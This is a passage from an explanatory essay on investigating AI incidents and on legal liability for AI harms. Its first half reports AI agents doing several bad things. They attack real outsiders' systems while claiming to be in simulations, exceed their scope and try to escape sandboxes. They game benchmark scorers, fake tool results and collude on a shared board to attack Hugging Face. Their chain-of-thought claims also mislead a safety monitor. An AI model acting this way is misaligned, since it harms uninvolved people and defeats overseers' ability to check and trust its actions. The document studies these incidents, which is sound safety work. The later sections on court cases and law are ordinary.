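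The investigators then added a line stating unambiguously that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet. After reading this, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Its beliefs therefore affected its behaviour, but only when the evidence was decisive. Mythos 5 seems to have continued until it was nearly certain that it would harm strangers, whereas a careful agent would stop if there was a serious chance of doing so.

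The third test used a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder worked much better when it was recent.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped at once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity creates momentum that overrides the instruction, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This matters for developers who state a rule only once, at the start of a long task. But the instruction's effect fell most sharply after the first turn and more slowly after that, so the figures do not show whether a rule would still have some effect hundreds of turns later.

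The model's answers to follow-up questions gave the investigators some reason to doubt its sincerity. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that its target was real from 5% to 1–2% or less after they asked this.

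Readings of the model's activations weakly supported the same conclusion. The investigators used a tool that describes activations in words to examine 234 actions in which the model's text called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

### Between misalignment and mistake

Whether Mythos 5 was misaligned depends on the definition. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software, but it then concluded with fair confidence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, so the incident does not clearly meet a definition that requires the model to see what it was actually doing as against its principals' intent.

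It doesn't look like a simple mistake either. The nurse's injection from the mislabelled vial counts as a mistake because nothing seemed wrong to her. If she had noticed an odd smell, told herself that the label must be right and injected the poison anyway, she would have been reckless, even if she sincerely believed the label by the time she acted. Such a case doesn't clearly count as either misalignment or a mistake.

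Anthropic counts recklessness as misalignment, whereas *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the similar overzealousness of Mythos Preview as a benign explanation. The disagreement is partly about words, since both accept that the models were pursuing the tasks people had given them. Anthropic's choice seems better for deciding what to fix. A model that was only misinformed should behave well once it has reason to doubt its information, but Mythos 5 often carried on after acknowledging that it had such a reason.

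The model's written reasoning also made oversight harder. Anthropic gave the transcript to one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when the investigators removed it. Statements about a simulation in the chain of thought had led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Anthropic's staff had relied on the same statements in July.

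### What stopped the other models

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, attacked real systems for a different reason. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. It spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real, ran tests, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

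That ending looks much better than Mythos 5's, but it may have been luck. When the investigators replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If a model that carried on once would keep doing so, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

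Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero, so evidence that the company was real contributed to the decision. When the investigators inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the company was real, the model always backed off. This shows that the model acts on that conclusion once it appears in its reasoning, but not that it would reach the conclusion unaided. In 75% of replays of its earlier deliberation, the model decided that the internet was simulated.

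The research model also showed bias in how it read evidence, though less than Mythos 5 did. During the run, it judged 31% of the evidence in its deliberation to indicate the real internet. A separate copy that was shown the same evidence one piece at a time judged 66% of it to do so. When asked about this afterwards, the model acknowledged at least some bias in every answer.

After failing to crack its practice target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It did not claim to be in a simulation, and in its reasoning it described the site and its users as real, yet it downloaded user records and deleted an account. In follow-up answers, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. When the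 investigators asked who had given that authorisation, it always conceded that it had none.

Replays of a key moment confirmed that authorisation affected the model's behaviour more than realism did. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% of those where it saw a record showing that the business had existed for years. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of these cases the model read from the system rather than altering or attacking it. A forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

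| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What stopped it in replays | What had little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Unambiguous evidence of a live system, or a scope reminder just before it acted | Certificates and similar signs that the system was real |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a sealed copy of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Seeing the real company's name, in most replays |
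| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | An operator's note forbidding access | A record showing that the company was real |

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has not studied this case as closely as the others, and considers it the least worrying because the model tried to stop.

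These differences are a good reason to replay individual incidents, since from the outside all four look like an AI system hacking strangers during a test. A clearer warning that targets are real would probably have little effect on Opus 4.7, which already knew they were, but a clear statement of what it may access would help a great deal.

### How far to trust Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic lists weaknesses in each of its methods. The models' answers depended on how the investigators phrased their questions, and language models graded most of the results. The replays could not fully reproduce the original environments, so another Claude model made up the tool outputs in the longer ones. Each replay also started partway through a run, after the model had done questionable things, so it may have continued partly because of the earlier text in its context.

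Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd, since trust in the models' statements led to the July verdict. The comparisons between edited and unedited replays seem to be the strongest evidence, and Anthropic has more confidence in them than in any other results that language models graded. It also says that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

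Anthropic was also investigating its own products. Its judgement that its models behaved badly is more credible because it reflects poorly on the company, although Anthropic also cites the incidents to support its call to pace AI development. Its reassurances need more independent support. These include its claims that the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment, that current training methods can probably address these failures, and that newer models do better. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check some of its analysis.

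The claim about newer models shows why outside checks are needed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right that it was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

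In later tests, it is also hard to tell whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it suspects a test. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Siren, an Anthropic test that deliberately leaves a gap in the model's sandbox. Four recent models misused what they found outside in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. But they also raised the possibility of a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, and the researchers do not know whether training or suspicion made them more careful. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explains newer models' behaviour in a related incident.

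Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic that is separate from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. A report of 5 November examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's work on the hacking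 incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by that date, so the September verdict is still mainly Anthropic's own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a larger incident in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research learned about it in six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts.

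The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must capture a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Many had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags they had generated.

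Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This is plausible even apart from what the agents wrote. They could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been of little use. But they lacked a way to make a cheat look genuine. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were worried about, so the generated flags would have worked without the attack.

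The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, so their false belief did not make the attack a mistake in the relevant sense. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". If their stated reasoning was accurate, the attack fits the definition of misalignment more clearly than anything in the Mythos 5 transcript, where the model kept writing that its targets were simulated.

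Wanting a high score on their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the other agents useful information. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, all small-scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

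The evidence on motive has a different weakness from Anthropic's. OpenAI did not give the investigators access to the main model involved, saying that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test the motive by changing that model's situation and rerunning it, as the forensics protocol recommends. They relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning and messages, and on other AI agents to search this material, which they describe as often unreliable.

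More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. They were reading the same messages and taking assignments from one another, so the 700 agents do not amount to 700 independent findings. An agent working alone might have attacked Hugging Face far less often, or never.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say its redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

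Their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Anthropic reports a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating can therefore make such attacks more likely, although the experiment does not prove that it caused the real one.

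### How the environment and the policy can both be causes

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause of its incidents and says the error exposed a second failure in the models' behaviour. Both can be causes because the harm needed both. If the network had been closed, as intended, the same actions would have stayed inside the exercise. If the models had stopped when they had reason to doubt that their targets were legitimate, the open network would probably have harmed nobody. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harm came from each.

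It is more useful to ask how much harm changing the model or changing its conditions would prevent. Suppose that one exercise in 1,000 is accidentally connected to the internet, and that a reckless model then causes serious harm 80% of the time and a more careful one 30% of the time, roughly as in Anthropic's simulation. The reckless model would cause serious harm in 0.8 of every 1,000 exercises. Switching to the careful model would reduce this to 0.3, while keeping the reckless model and making accidental connections ten times rarer would reduce it to 0.08.

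In this example, fixing the environment prevents more harm, but only in exercises that should be closed. Many agents need internet access to do their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A misconfigured network cannot explain these actions, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access.

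Besides providing an opportunity, the environment gave the models false information and, in several cases, a task they could not finish. When the investigators gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task and promised not to penalise it, the model used the command every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. Such a command might have prevented that incident without any change to the policy or the network. The early version of Opus 4.6 would presumably have used one too, since it tried to quit eight times. OpenAI's agents also began looking for ways to cheat when many of them had impossible tasks.

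A model's policy can itself be traced to training decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, it continued training from a midpoint of the Mythos 5 run with a wider range of such exercises. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

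Mythos 5's developer has not found a single root cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, which may have biased models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. But this became less common during training, so there is no clear sign that training rewarded it.

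Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in about 59% of simulated software tasks unrelated to hacking. Those tasks were impossible to complete within the sandbox, and an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday work. Anthropic says it does not know how often ordinary users give an agent an impossible task or leave its permissions unclear, which it would need to know to estimate the risk in everyday work.

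## Who answers for the harm

During a test that should have had no internet access, Claude Mythos 5 entered a security firm's live database. Anthropic's investigators wanted to know what this revealed about the model, but the firm presumably cared more about who would repair the damage. Replays and probes can't determine who is responsible for that, because a company may have to answer for an output that reveals almost nothing about its model.

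Any harmful output raises three questions, which can have different answers: whose actions contributed to the harm, what the output shows about the model, and who has a duty to explain the harm, pay for it or prevent a repeat.

| Case | What the output shows about the model | Who contributed to the harm | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger jailbreaks a public chatbot and uses the answer to injure someone | Its refusals are weak, but little about its ordinary conduct | The stranger and the developer | The stranger for the injury, and the developer for any reasonable safeguard it left out |
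| A serving fault makes a chatbot comply where its weights favour refusal | Almost nothing | The company running the servers | The company running the servers |
| An outsider poisons the training data, and a user types the trigger by accident | It has learned a harmful response | The outsider and the developer | The outsider and the developer |
| An airline's chatbot promises a discount that the airline doesn't offer | It can state a policy wrongly | The airline, and perhaps its software supplier | The airline |
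| A user asks for a polite email and sends it as part of a fraud | Nothing of concern | The user | The user |

In the jailbreak case, the developer's duty doesn't depend on the model being disposed to hurt people. A swimming pool has no such disposition, but its owner should still fence it because children climb in. Conversely, an agent that sabotages a simulated company in a sealed test may reveal a great deal about its policy, but it injures nobody, so there is no damage to pay for.

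In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to press coverage quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, so it didn't need to find out why the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

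### What each party can control and foresee

The developer chooses the training data, safety training and filters, and can test a model for months before anyone else uses it. It can retrain or withdraw a model it hosts, though it can't recall weights it has published. It won't predict every jailbreak, but it knows people will find some.

A developer can foresee the conduct of its users as a group better than the conduct of any one user. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a petition by lawyers suing OpenAI, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). If one user in a million got around a safeguard during a crisis each week, OpenAI could expect about 700 such users a week, even though it could not name them in advance.

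OpenAI relies on the narrower kind of foresight in a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That may be a good answer to the claim that it failed to warn the victims, because a warning would have required knowing about a particular person. It is a weaker answer to a claim about design, because a developer can build safeguards against a predictable number of dangerous users without identifying any of them.

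A deployer builds a product on a model, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides who may use it. A bank that lets an agent move money can foresee the cost of a mistaken transfer better than the model's developer. But if another company trained the model, the deployer usually can't inspect the training data, so it has little chance of finding a hidden trigger. In the Grok incidents, xAI was both developer and deployer, so blaming the instructions instead of the model did not shift responsibility to anyone else.

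Users control what they type and whether they act on the answer. Most can't foresee much of the harm, because a chatbot's wrong answers look like its right ones and users have no way to know that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations. A child, or an adult in the middle of a delusion, may control what they type but be unable to judge the reply. Breaking the terms of use doesn't show that a user understood the danger.

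An attacker can foresee the harm most clearly, since causing it is usually the aim. But attackers are often anonymous or unable to pay, and if only they were held responsible, developers would have less reason to fix known weaknesses. It would be unfair, though, to expect a developer to stop every attack. Some take months of skilled work, and a filter strict enough to block them might refuse many legitimate requests. A developer is more clearly at fault if it leaves open an attack that takes little effort, is widely known and is easy to block.

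Evaluators set out to provoke harmful behaviour, so they can hardly claim to be surprised by it. They also control the test network, the permissions and the tasks. The outsiders affected by the break-ins during Anthropic's security exercises had not agreed to take part, so the organisers had a strong duty to contain the exercises. That duty holds whether the models were reckless or merely misinformed.

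### Whether the model can answer for anything

For some harms, no person or company may be clearly at fault. For example, a well-tested agent might find a destructive shortcut that no reasonable evaluator would have looked for. People may then be tempted to hold the model responsible.

In one sense we can already hold a model responsible for harm. If a propensity of its policy explains the harm, the harm is attributable to the model, and developers act on that judgement when they retrain it. A more ambitious proposal would make AI systems legal persons. Companies are already legal persons that can own property, so a legislature could require every deployed model to have its own insurance fund. Victims could then claim from the fund without proving which human was careless. A model might also answer for harm by explaining what it did and helping to undo it. Training models to do this could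 be useful even if they don't understand guilt, since damage is easier to repair when it is reported promptly.

The insurance fund adds little, because the developer or deployer would have to supply the money, and a law could make them pay directly. Punishing the model also works poorly. People avoid crimes partly because they expect to suffer for them, but the run that did the damage has usually ended, and the next one will have no memory of it. Retraining changes later behaviour, but a developer should retrain a dangerous model whether or not the model deserves it. A model's explanation of its output may also be worthless, since Lindsey's prefill experiment showed that models can invent reasons for words they didn't choose.

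Companies might also blame the model to avoid responsibility. Michael Duffy, a legal scholar quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee, urges caution about legal personhood for AI because it could let those who profit from a system avoid liability for the harm it does. In principle, holding a model responsible need not reduce anyone else's responsibility. An employer often has to pay for harm an employee does at work, although the employee is responsible too. But Air Canada tried to avoid liability for a few hundred dollars by blaming its chatbot, so the worry is realistic. Until a model has assets, lasting memory and something to lose, holding it accountable seems to offer victims nothing they couldn't get from the companies behind it.

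### Copied articles and song lyrics

Two copyright disputes have depended partly on whether the prompt or the model was to blame for copied text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024), the newspaper's exhibits contained hundreds of near-verbatim copies of its articles, which the model had produced when given snippets of their text.

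In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024) reports OpenAI's claim that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT using "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". OpenAI also said the prompts exploited a "bug" it had promised to address. The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

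Both of OpenAI's explanations could be true, since an unusual prompt can exploit a real weakness in a model. But neither would show that the articles weren't stored in the model's weights. If someone supplies three sentences of an article and the model reproduces the next thirty sentences word for word, it must have learned them in training, unless it could look the article up. The hacking claim is more relevant to how often ordinary readers would get free articles from ChatGPT, and so to how much the Times lost.

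In March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed, including one that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft had challenged the direct infringement claims only on the ground that they were filed too late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025). In October 2025, Stein also let a group of authors pursue claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports. These rulings decided only which claims could go forward, so they left open whether the Times's prompts amounted to an attack.

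A German court has gone further and held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word. GEMA, which manages music rights, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics, which were by nine German authors. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I upheld most of GEMA's claims, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court reasoned that the prompts were simple, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and was responsible for their architecture, according to an English version of its press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

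If a simple request brings out the lyrics, copying is part of how the model ordinarily behaves, and the company that trained it is the obvious one to answer for it. According to AFP's *German court rules against OpenAI in copyright case* (2025), the court also found that memorising the lyrics in the models was itself an infringement. On that view, it would not excuse OpenAI if users rarely retrieved them.

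The emphasis on simple prompts may leave room for a different result when a user pastes in most of a song or writes an elaborate jailbreak. But *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, by the law firm Härting, summarises the reasoning more broadly, saying that the ability to memorise lyrics comes solely from the provider's side and that the model largely determines the output. That reasoning would apply to complicated prompts too.

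The court dismissed a separate claim about the incorrect attribution of altered lyrics and left the amount of damages for later. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, predicted an appeal. In January 2026, the law firm CMS's case tracker still listed the November judgment as the status of the case.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

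OpenAI replied in November that, if anything could be called a cause of Adam Raine's death, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had contributed (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*). The company said that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past warnings (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

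OpenAI's defence combines claims that need different evidence. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death. If Adam disguised his requests, that is relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen and whether he shared the fault. But if a slight rewording was enough to get past a warning, OpenAI should have expected people to try it. None of these claims shows how ChatGPT generally responds to teenagers in distress.

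The 100 referrals help OpenAI somewhat, because they are evidence that a safeguard often worked. But they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger in one person's messages, and OpenAI could have designed it to respond more strongly after the tenth or fiftieth sign. The number is also hard to interpret without the total number of dangerous exchanges. A hundred referrals in 110 dangerous exchanges would be a much better record than a hundred in 1,000.

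No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the Raine family's opposition, and paused all of them until a trial judge could take over. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described basic questions as unsettled, including whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If a judge agreed that it is a service rather than a product, the product liability claims could fail before the court considered misuse, though the negligence claims might survive.

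An earlier case against the chatbot company Character Technologies offers limited guidance. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product, but a defence-side article, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

One incident can also raise several questions of cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and each estate sued OpenAI. In April 2026, a federal judge let the case from Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one from his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot's behaviour caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it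 caused Soelberg's.

The number of cases is growing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Foreseeable misuse under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) would set clearer limits on a misuse defence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985. The directive applies to software, including cloud-based AI systems. It counts AI providers (as defined in the EU's AI Act) as manufacturers, who can be liable even if they were not careless. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

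A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. Under the directive's recitals, which help courts interpret its articles, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". This would probably cover a teenager who ignores a chatbot's age limit, but it might not cover a criminal asking for help with a weapon.

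| Argument a company might make | Effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| The user broke the terms of use | A contract can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person |
| The company warned users | Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe |
| An attacker exploited a weakness | This doesn't reduce liability if the product was defective |
| The injured person was also at fault | A court may reduce or remove liability |
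| The system behaved unexpectedly | A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable |
| A later update introduced the defect | This is no excuse if the manufacturer controlled the update |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | This is a defence if scientific knowledge at the time made discovery impossible, though member states may remove it for some products |

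Under the rule on attackers, a jailbreak doesn't excuse a defective model, but a court must first decide that the model was defective. Since a long enough search will break almost any model, the public can't reasonably expect perfect resistance. Courts will have to decide how much resistance people are entitled to expect, and the effort a jailbreak takes seems a sensible place to start.

The directive also excludes many of the harms discussed so far. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data, excluding some professional property and data. It would not have covered Moffatt's airfare, GEMA's lyrics or the security firm's database. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so a developer might argue that harmful advice is only information. An injured user would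 reply that the defect lies in the software that generated it.

Responsibility can also move from one company to another. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the new version. A deployer that fine-tunes an open model until it becomes dangerous could therefore be liable for the resulting harm. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

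### California's bar on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

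California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, so the law mainly blocks a defence that might be tried in future. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

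AB 316 therefore wouldn't stop a developer from arguing that a user jailbroke its model or that someone planted an instruction in a file. OpenAI's defence in Raine blames a user, so it isn't the kind of defence the law bars. The law also doesn't make developers automatically liable, since the injured person still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim.

The boundary may be hard to draw in practice. A company that can't argue that the agent acted by itself might argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments are almost the same, but the law allows the second as evidence about foreseeability. The EU directive's recitals address this more directly by leaving the manufacturer responsible for unexpected behaviour.

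### Who gains from each explanation

A company that blames a user, an attacker or a software fault protects its model's reputation and may reduce its liability. It can also keep selling the model without retraining it. xAI stood to gain in these ways when it claimed that Grok's posts had nothing to do with the underlying language model, as did OpenAI when it claimed that the Times had hacked ChatGPT.

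Critics have the opposite incentive. If a transcript seems to reveal what a model is really like, a lawyer has a stronger case, a journalist has a better headline and a rival company can use it in its advertising. Researchers have a similar incentive, since a paper about a scheming model will attract more attention than one about an ambiguous prompt.

These incentives matter because each side chooses which evidence to present, though an interested party can still be right. OpenAI accused the Times of cherry-picking its examples, and to judge that, a reader would need to know how many attempts produced them. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case is similarly hard to judge on its own.

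Liability rules can change these incentives. If a company has to pay for a defective product whether or not an attacker was involved, it gains less by calling every failure an attack. But liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because an internal study that finds a harmful propensity may help someone sue them. Under the European Union's directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose required relevant evidence. This discourages companies from hiding results, but a company that never ran the tests has no results to disclose.

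### Records that would let outsiders check

Outsiders can test a company's explanation only if someone has kept the right records.

| Record | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The full transcript, with standing instructions, stored memories, tool results and filter decisions | Whether someone attacked the model, and how the safeguards responded |
| The exact weights and software build, with the date of every change | Whether the harm began with a fault or an update |
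| The sampling settings and the number of attempts | Whether someone picked out a rare output |
| A preserved copy of the model and its environment | Whether the harm recurs in replays, and which changes stop it |
| Rates of harm in similar conversations | Whether the output was typical |

Critics should keep such records too. OpenAI complained that the Times had not disclosed the parameters behind its examples, according to Bloomberg Government. The complaint was reasonable, whatever the merits of OpenAI's wider argument, because nobody can replay an output without knowing how it was produced. The EU directive also lets a defendant request evidence from the person suing it.

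The model itself may be the most valuable record to preserve and the easiest to lose. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no access to the main model. Companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of each model's weights at release, so that outsiders could confirm that a later replay used the same weights.

Full disclosure to the public would often be wrong, because transcripts can contain a person's private thoughts and model weights are trade secrets. Under the EU directive, courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can restrict who sees confidential material. They can also require a company to present technical evidence in a form that others can understand, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

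An injured person in the EU will normally have ten years from a product's release to bring a claim. Companies replace their models much faster than that, so if a developer deletes old weights, nobody might be able to rerun the model when a case reaches court.
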